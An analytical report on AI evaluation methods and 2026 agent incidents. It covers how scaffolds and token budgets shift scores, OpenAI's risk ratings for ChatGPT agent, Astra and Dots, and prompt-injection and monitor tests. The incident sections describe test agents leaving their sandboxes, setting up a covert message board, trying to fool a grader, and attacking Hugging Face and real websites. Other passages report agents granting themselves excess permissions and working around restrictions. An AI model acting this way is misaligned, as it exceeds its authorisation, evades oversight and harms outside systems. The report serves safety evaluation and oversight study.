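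*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports some large gaps on that small version: Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports smaller effects on the full SWE-bench Verified, where changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

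Large effects also occur with newer models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four general scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added Claude Code and Codex with their makers' own models. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra moved in opposite directions:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
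| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between runs. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. GPT-6 Astra solved seven more in PI, which is much weaker evidence of a real difference. The finding that a good scaffold for one model can be a poor one for another is therefore more secure than the exact ranking.

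In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Starace ran each model in ReAct and in two scaffolds that separated planning from action, with three attempts per question, and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5.

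The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser, while the others had a search tool, so the planning steps may not explain the whole difference. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

### Token budgets

A scaffold also limits how long a model may work, usually by capping the number of tokens. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, studied this limit in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts the scaffold told it whether each answer was right. The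 table gives the average gain across models when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
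| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |

The two large gains are also very uncertain, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. Part of the benefit came from letting models submit more than one answer, since a task counted as solved if any answer was right. Like the repeated attempts in the running example, this scoring fits an attacker's situation better than an ordinary user's.

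The gains in software are small partly because the starting point was high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A developer that stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed most of this gain, while one that allowed 7 million would have missed very little.

Larger budgets seem to matter most in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average attempt at the highest limit cost about $10, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

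AISI also estimated the length of security task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer could therefore report either figure for the same weights, depending only on when it stopped the test.

In an earlier comparison, AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. It could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the scaffold, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

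It is also unclear how far the gains continue. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models leveled off on one such network. The weaker had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and the stronger had already completed most of the steps.

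Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting gave an equal or lower score than a lower setting in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Those settings controlled how much a model reasoned, whereas AISI's budgets also covered running commands, finding mistakes and trying again.

### What decides the size of the effect

These results probably depend most on how strong the original scaffold was. In one study that Liu and Han describe, the same coding scaffold scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a complete one. That 54-point gain came from fixing an inadequate connection, so it is very little evidence of how much an even better scaffold would add.

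Li and colleagues found similar faults when they read the agents' work. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so 34 attempts ended with the agent waiting for a command that never finished. Another scaffold stopped attempts after several identical errors, which mostly hurt Kimi K3 because that model kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. The models could often recover from a mistake if the scaffold returned a usable error message.

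Scaffolds seem to make less difference when the models and the scaffolds are both good. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports GPT-4o scores on software tasks ranging from 23% to 39% depending on the scaffold. For recent Claude models the range is only 73% to 78%, though this comparison mixes Opus 4 with Opus 4.5. Epoch AI once concluded that the scaffold determines scores on SWE-bench Verified "as much as the model's raw capabilities". Liu and Han's results suggest that this is no longer true of competent scaffolds on that benchmark, but Li and colleagues show it can still be true on harder tasks.

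How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. A bare model cannot repair a program it has no way to open, so almost any working scaffold greatly improves on none, and most recent studies therefore compare scaffolds with one another instead of with a bare model. A medical question, however, may need only knowledge, and extra tokens barely improved performance on HealthBench. AISI thinks that larger token budgets help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

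Tools can also raise a score without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. When Liu and Han first gave their agents web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han threw out those runs and cut off network access. A developer testing for a dangerous ability needs to check for this too, or it may mistake looking up an answer for working one out.

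The effect of training is less clear. The CORE-Bench organisers suggested that Opus 4.5 did so well in Claude Code because Anthropic had tuned the model to work with that scaffold. Alternatively, they suggested, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. Liu and Han cite evidence that tuning can have such an effect, with models fine-tuned on one scaffold losing up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

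Yet a company's own scaffold isn't reliably the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 got its highest score in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex. Training a model to use tools may also make an elaborate scaffold less necessary. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 36 or 37 in Claude Code.

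### How long one good test stays valid

Suppose a developer tests a new model once, in the best scaffold it has, and the model scores 45% against a threshold of 50%. That 5-point margin is very thin, even before anyone builds a better scaffold. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 points. The developer would need more tasks or repeated runs to be confident that the model was below the threshold.

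The developer also cannot assume that its best scaffold for earlier models is the best one for this model. A team that chose PI because GPT-6 Astra did well in it would have measured Claude Opus 5 at 30% instead of 57%. Trying several scaffolds on each new model would catch this kind of error. They should include one that the developer trained the model to use and a very simple one.

The token budget needs similar care. Suppose that each doubling of the token limit adds 3 points, and that the model scored 45% with 10 million tokens. It would reach the 50% threshold after 5/3 doublings, at about 32 million tokens. If the price of tokens then fell by a little over two-thirds, an attacker could reach the threshold for the cost of the original test, without improving the scaffold. A developer can reduce this risk by raising the limit until the score stops improving, or by reporting how the score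 was still changing when the test ended.

None of these studies gives a standard period after which a result expires. The 42% on CORE-Bench was out of date within about a week. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the retested models did significantly better. But when Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, its score on the 45 hardest tasks was within one task of the results from the current release.

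The evidence therefore fits occasional jumps better than steady decay. A fixed schedule alone, such as the six-month rule in Anthropic's earlier policy, could have left the CORE-Bench result uncorrected for almost half a year. A developer should also test again when it adds a major tool, adopts a very different scaffold or greatly increases the token limit. To save money, it could first rerun only the tasks that the model had failed, with a few reruns in the old scaffold for comparison, and repeat the whole test if the model solved clearly more of them in the new scaffold.

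## Two OpenAI agent products: ChatGPT agent and Dots

A new scaffold can change a model's score a lot or hardly at all, so a developer that turns a model into an agent must decide how much to retest. OpenAI made this decision for two products under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. ChatGPT agent, launched on July 17, 2025, used a newly trained model, and OpenAI ran a full set of capability tests. Dots, launched on September 29, 2026, used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 26 days earlier. OpenAI kept Astra's capability ratings for Dots and focused its new testing on behaviour and safeguards.

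### What OpenAI rated as High in 2025

ChatGPT agent could research a topic on the web, operate a visual browser, run code in a terminal, and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3", so both the weights and the combination of tools were new.

OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the test for High. But its earlier models had come close to that threshold, and it thought several small improvements could together take a model past it.

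The rating therefore formally applied to the launch, but OpenAI based it on what the model might be able to do. Fortune (2025) called ChatGPT agent the first "product" to receive the rating, while NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying "the system" as High without waiting for proof. The distinction mattered little at the time because OpenAI released the model and the product together. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the High rating to a named model, gpt-5-thinking, and described the decision as similar to the one for ChatGPT agent.

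The best evidence on how much the tools contributed came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on tasks that depended on finding and combining sources, and about as well on tasks that gained little from this. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required a literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap. Still, the improvement seems to have come mainly from better use of tools rather than greater knowledge of biology.

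The agent apparently began working differently while SecureBio was testing it. Instead of carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code, it answered after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. OpenAI does not explain the change. A tester who had seen only the single-step answers would have underestimated the product.

### Tests with and without browsing

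ChatGPT agent's users always had a browser, but OpenAI turned browsing off for many of the capability tests. "Refusals removed" in the table means OpenAI used a version of the model trained to help with almost any request.

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Refusals removed, browsing on | No better than earlier models |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | Refusals removed, browsing on | Best score yet, but below the median expert's 42% |
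| Over 100 hacking challenges | Linux command line with attack tools, browsing off | About the same as o3 |
| Attacks on two simulated networks | The same command line, browsing off | Succeeded only when given part of the solution code |
| Replicating AI research papers | With and without browsing | About the same as o3 both ways |

OpenAI turned browsing off because a model might look up a solution instead of working it out, as some coding agents did in Liu and Han's experiment. This is a good reason when the solutions are public, because an attacker's real target has no published answer. But an attacker would use a browser to read technical documentation and learn about known flaws, so a test without a browser can underestimate the danger.

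A developer can leave the browser on without this problem if the questions are unpublished. OpenAI had such a set in biology, covering practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, and browsing improved scores on it somewhat.

Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with a version with its refusals removed. They rated its biological knowledge close to a specialist's but found it weaker on tasks that required tools, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. If glitches were the cause, OpenAI could have made the agent more capable by repairing the software around the model, without further training.

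### Safeguards in the model and the product

To address the biological risk, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor around it. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decided whether the content was safe to show. The monitor covered all of the agent's traffic, including its answers and its calls to external tools. OpenAI also banned users who tried to get help with weapons.

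Other safeguards dealt with mistakes and with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. These safeguards belonged more clearly to the product:

- The agent asked for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email.
- In sensitive places such as an email account, "watch mode" paused the browser if the user became inactive or left the conversation.
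- The terminal could make only limited network requests, mainly to download images and certain datasets.
- ChatGPT's memory was off.

OpenAI said it might later revisit watch mode, the network limits and the lack of memory. Loosening any of these restrictions would have raised the risk of prompt injection without changing the model's weights or the biology rating.

The product's safeguards mattered because the model alone did not resist every attack. In one test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it to them. The model resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent. These figures exclude the effect of the confirmations, filters and other protections around the model.

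OpenAI tested the biology safeguards through early versions of the product's web interface. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the problems or decided after review that its rules allowed the content.

In another study, people without a biology background took quizzes about two biological threats. Those using ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other, while those using search engines and other ordinary resources averaged 44.7% and 37.8%. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so the results are weak evidence about what the model could do without them.

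OpenAI had documented some earlier agents in less depth. The original Operator had its own card and ratings in January 2025 (OpenAI, *Operator System Card*, 2025). When OpenAI moved Operator to a version of o3 that May, it published an addendum to o3's card and kept the older Operator's safety approach (OpenAI, 2025). It also used an addendum for Codex, a coding agent that worked without internet access (OpenAI, *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card*, 2025). OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* placed o3 below High in every area, so an addendum was a reasonable format as long as further training and new tools did not take the agent over a threshold. ChatGPT agent had a broader set of tools than either Operator or Codex, and OpenAI was no longer confident that it was below High.

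### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and it paused any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw, the code that fixed it and debugging tools, and has to produce a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, possibly in part because it recalled old flaws from its training. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled.

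OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra took full control in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September. Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

The table shows some of the other results alongside those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. The security company Irregular ran the last two tests.

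| Test | What the model had | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how 262 compiled programs function | The programs without their source code; four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking out of or through 22 software components | Source code and an isolated test environment | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| 226 challenges on real software and hardware | An isolated environment without public internet | 86 solved | 34 solved |
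| 10 long attack scenarios | An isolated environment without public internet | 9 solved at least once | 6 solved at least once |

The most direct evidence for the Critical rating came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. The model ran in the standard Codex harness with web access and up to 64 subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a task.

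After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

OpenAI assigned the rating to the model, but the tests that most directly supported it used a complete agent. Testing an agent is consistent with the definition of Critical, but it means the rating is not a measure of Astra's weights alone.

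Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. It is hard to say what caused the difference, because Irregular used different targets from OpenAI's and its tests had no access to the public internet. The threshold also requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes only two such targets in its own expert-led tests. The rating therefore involved some judgement, but waiting for attacks on more systems would have been a poor way to decide.

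The phrase "with the right tools and access" also covers how much OpenAI allows a customer to do. Its Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security teams a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests. In a test of writing attacks that prove a flaw exists, OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI notes that the published results on the 20 recent V8 flaws also came from the Daybreak Blue version, not the one most customers use.

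A framework that rated each product as sold might give these two versions very different ratings. OpenAI instead gave the model one rating and restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced functions at first.

### What OpenAI tested again for Dots

Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can use a customer's connected accounts. It handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often delegates tasks to subagents. A time budget guides how long it works. Dots are a close real-world match for the running example, in which a developer adds tools, email and persistence to unchanged weights.

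In the appendix on Dots, OpenAI describes them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities" and reports no new capability tests. For biology and cybersecurity, it repeats Astra's ratings and refers readers to Astra's results. The appendix does not mention AI self-improvement, the third area the framework tracks.

One week earlier, OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same document. Both were weaker than Astra, but OpenAI tested their capabilities because they were new models, and rated both High in biology and cybersecurity. It did not run new capability tests for the new scaffold.

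OpenAI did much more to test how Dots behaved. The main new tests were these:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails mixed with ordinary ones | 100 runs with 166 attacks each | No successful attacks |
| Malicious emails refined after each failure | 2,638 attempts | No successful attacks |
| Permission or scope changes during a task | 49 runs | 45 passed, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission |
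| Misleading notifications that encourage an inappropriate action | 151 tasks | No misaligned actions |
| A chain of related tasks with different limits | 7 or 12 tasks per run | Moderate violations in 8.6% of the shorter runs and 19.7% of the longer ones |

The first result covers 16,600 malicious emails, but a Dot with lasting access to an inbox could receive many more than any test includes. If a test finds no failures in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which here is about 0.018% per email. At that rate, an account that received 1,000 such emails would have about a 16% chance of at least one successful attack (1 − 0.99982¹⁰⁰⁰).

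The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But the emails in one run may not be independent, and OpenAI completed only 100 runs. Human testers did find weaknesses, though their attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules in response but launched Dots while it was still working on some known vulnerabilities.

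To study persistence, OpenAI gave Astra deadlines ranging from four minutes to one year, along with a simulated clock and a way to wait. In one test, the model tried to get around a warning prohibiting an action in 17.2% of attempts with the four-minute deadline and 15.0% with the one-year deadline. The difference is small, and OpenAI notes that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting. An agent waiting on a simulated clock also doesn't have to keep track of a year's worth of emails, permissions and earlier decisions.

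The chains of tasks came closer to testing this. For each task, the agent had to use business records, earlier decisions and common sense to work out what it was allowed to do, often without anyone telling it that the limits had changed. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but it did see moderate ones, including carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document without authorisation.

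If every task had the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve (1 − 0.914^(12/7)). The observed rate was 19.7%, which suggests that the risk per task may grow as the history gets longer, though two data points are too few to establish a trend. Even if the risk per task stayed constant at the level implied by the twelve-task result, an agent would have about an 84% chance of at least one moderate violation in 100 tasks. A Dot could easily do 100 tasks for one customer, though OpenAI describes the consequences of moderate violations as limited.

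OpenAI also prepared a new Safeguards Report for Dots, which its Safety Advisory Group considered before launch. OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to the new harness and checked whether its misuse monitor worked as well there as in Codex. The monitor blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack simulations in both. It blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in Dots, compared with 85% in the baseline.

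### Whether Dots could inherit Astra's ratings

Dots' inheritance of Astra's cybersecurity rating was sound. Astra was already rated Critical, the highest level, so a higher score in the Dots harness could not have changed the rating. A lower score should not have changed it either, because a customer who found Dots limiting could use Astra in Codex. OpenAI had also tested Astra in a strong scaffold, with web access, dozens of subagents and up to 41 hours to work on one target, which is fairly close to what a Dot can do.

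But Critical has no upper limit. If an agent that can work for weeks finds many more flaws than Astra did in 41 hours, the possible harm grows without changing the label. A new capability test would then help OpenAI decide how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI could have rerun the test on the 20 recent V8 flaws in the Dots harness with modest effort, since it was already comparing behaviour in the two harnesses.

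The argument that Astra had no higher rating to reach also applies only to cybersecurity. In biology, Astra was rated High, and OpenAI had found it below the indicative Critical threshold on all four current tests. In these tests, the model had to predict biological results, such as how well a modified virus shell would assemble. Dots probably would not change those scores much, because Astra already had suitable software for several of the tests.

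Biological capability can also become Critical if a model connected to tools and equipment can create a biological threat from start to finish. Experts advising OpenAI identified operational assistance and laboratory automation among the main obstacles, but none of the four tests measures either directly. An agent that can contact suppliers and follow up for weeks might help more with these than a model answering questions. It would still need laboratory access and a way past the safeguards, so the missing test leaves a gap in the evidence but does not suggest that Dots are close to Critical.

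The case for inheriting is weakest in AI self-improvement, where Astra was below High. In one test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. The High threshold depends on how much an AI helps OpenAI's own researchers, and an assistant that keeps working overnight might help more than the same model in separate sessions. OpenAI's staff were using Dots before launch. Dots may well have added little, since Astra's tests involved long agent tasks, including five-hour attempts to improve another model, but OpenAI should have said so and rerun at least the debugging test.

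OpenAI was right not to let Dots inherit Astra's safeguards without further testing, because Astra's behaviour varied considerably between settings. It never attacked the decoy services in a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in. But in simulated hacking exercises run by AISI, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulations, so the higher rate may overstate how often it would attack such targets in the real world.

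A simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work produced an example closer to Dots. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available permission in several connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. Serious problems were rare (34 flags in 54,218 tasks), but a bad permission given to a recurring agent can keep causing harm after the original task ends.

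Some of ChatGPT agent's safeguards would also be a poor fit for Dots. Pausing whenever the user leaves would defeat the purpose of an agent that works while its owner sleeps. Dots rely more on rules about when to ask for confirmation, a second model that reviews certain actions, and monitoring. The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent, so it may not be able to stop an action before it happens. That may be acceptable if the agent writes bad code, but an email to the wrong person is much harder to undo.

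The comparison of misuse monitors is also incomplete, because the reported results cover only cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps, and a Dot could spread that work over weeks of small tasks across email, files and subagents. A monitor that works well on a single conversation may not detect that these tasks are part of the same project.

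## Incidents with agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's new tests for Dots mostly concerned behaviour, and incidents that summer had given the company good reason to test it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found that its models had attacked or misused real websites. In both cases, much of what went wrong depended on factors that a capability rating doesn't cover, such as how many copies of a model were running and what they could access.

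### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Many of the agents worked for days. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and some found they could use it to leave one another messages. Agents also found ways onto the internet.

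METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board from July 8 to 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines on July 19.

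The agents gained nothing from the attack, even on the test itself. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But the public paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag, and they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so they could have passed by simply submitting the flag.

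METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, but also describes their reasoning about the grader. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

The evidence is better on numbers than on motive. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The team could not read them all, so it relied heavily for the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that its AI analysts often adopted the agents' perspective uncritically.

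### Which models took part, and how OpenAI had rated them

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model, which was similar in scale to Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but a different internal model from Astra's family took part in the July 19 activity on OpenAI's own network.

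The 95% figure does not show how much more dangerous the internal model was than Sol. That comparison would require knowing how many copies of each model OpenAI had launched, and OpenAI withheld some figures on the size of the experiments.

In September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it had not given that rating to GPT-5.6 Sol or the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore rated High at most in July. OpenAI does not appear to have published any rating for the internal model, and it had promised to publish results only for major deployments.

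OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not clearly require safeguards for the July agents. OpenAI was not deploying them, so any safeguards for a High rating were not yet due. A Critical rating would have required protection during development, but OpenAI had not given them one. The rule on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use might have applied, but it is doubtful whether running a test counts as such use.

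Timing is also a problem, because developers run tests like ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model is. Testing therefore has to come before the rating that would require protections during the test. OpenAI could avoid this by assuming that a model needs those protections until the results are in, as it nearly did with Astra in August.

The harm at Hugging Face was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the agents' abilities are harder to classify. The agents found and used several previously unknown flaws without human direction, and OpenAI describes their targets as hardened production environments. This resembles the part of the Critical threshold that concerns a "tool-augmented model".

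It is unclear whether 700 agents working together count as one tool-augmented model. OpenAI allowed up to 64 subagents in its later tests of Astra, so it evidently accepts that a model's ability includes what a team of its copies can do. The July attack involved about eleven times as many agents, most of them with separate tasks, and the framework sets no limit on how many agents can count as one model.

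### Capability, access, numbers and communication

The attack needed a capable model, since any number of weaker agents with the same access would probably have failed to find the flaws. A cybersecurity rating measures this capability well.

The agents' tendencies also mattered. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. In some cases, training had rewarded such behaviour. These tendencies are in the weights, so a test of the model could have revealed them, but a capability rating would not, because it measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

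Even a tendency that comes from a model's weights can depend heavily on the scaffold. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of a released product. By contrast, most of the competent scaffolds that Liu and Han compared gave scores within a few points of one another. A scaffold may therefore affect an agent's behavior much more than its ability to solve problems.

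The 100-fold figure calls for some caution because OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, changed the harness and the prompt together, and designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong. Even a large reduction per agent may be too small when there are many agents. If 10% of agents would attack outside infrastructure under the test harness and 0.1% under the product harness, the number of attackers among 10,000 agents would fall from 1,000 to 10, which could still be enough to start a message board.

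Several of the missing safeguards were separate from the model weights. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because they would have interfered with measuring the models' full ability. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. OpenAI found that auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined.

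There was a good reason to turn off the classifiers, but it doesn't apply to monitoring, because monitoring an agent doesn't have to change its score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

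The selection of tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and METR reports that many of the test's tasks are impossible to complete as intended. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board, and some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow.

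The number of agents and the communication between them reinforce each other, as a calculation with invented values shows. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an important discovery. In a test of 100 separate agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 1%. With 10,000 agents, the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The expected number of agents that end up with the discovery is one if they cannot communicate and about 6,300 if they all read the same message board. The weights and each agent's individual ability are the same in both cases.

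The July agents did share discoveries in this way. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. When the attack grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined. While one coordinating agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest.

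METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents had found no general way to fool the grader by July 13, and they sometimes got in one another's way. Some agents refused to take part because they recognised the attack as unethical.

Agents also built on what earlier agents had discovered. On July 19, agents running on the model from Astra's family regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. Testing a fresh copy of the model in a clean environment would miss this kind of advantage.

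A cautious rating of the model could still have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had rated the internal model Critical from the start and isolated it accordingly, the number of agents and the message board would have mattered much less. A rating can protect against dangers it does not describe if it triggers controls strong enough for any setting. But the developer must then apply those controls to every use of the model, including uses that would have been safe without them.

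### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. The tests involved Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the test environment connected to the internet.

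These models already had internet access, so they did not need to break out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Like OpenAI's agents, the models lacked the safeguards against hacking included in the released products.

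Only a few cases occurred in 141,000 runs, so a test with a few hundred runs would very probably have found none. That rate is a poor guide to how the models behave online, though, because most of the runs presumably had no internet connection. A capability rating could not have warned Anthropic of the danger either, because the models were doing more or less what the exercise asked of them, and the mistake was in the environment they ran in.

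On September 1, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked other recent tests for escapes. In tests that used its own isolation software, it found no model that had broken through to unauthorized outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to the compromise of an outside system.

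Anthropic described a wider range of cases on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

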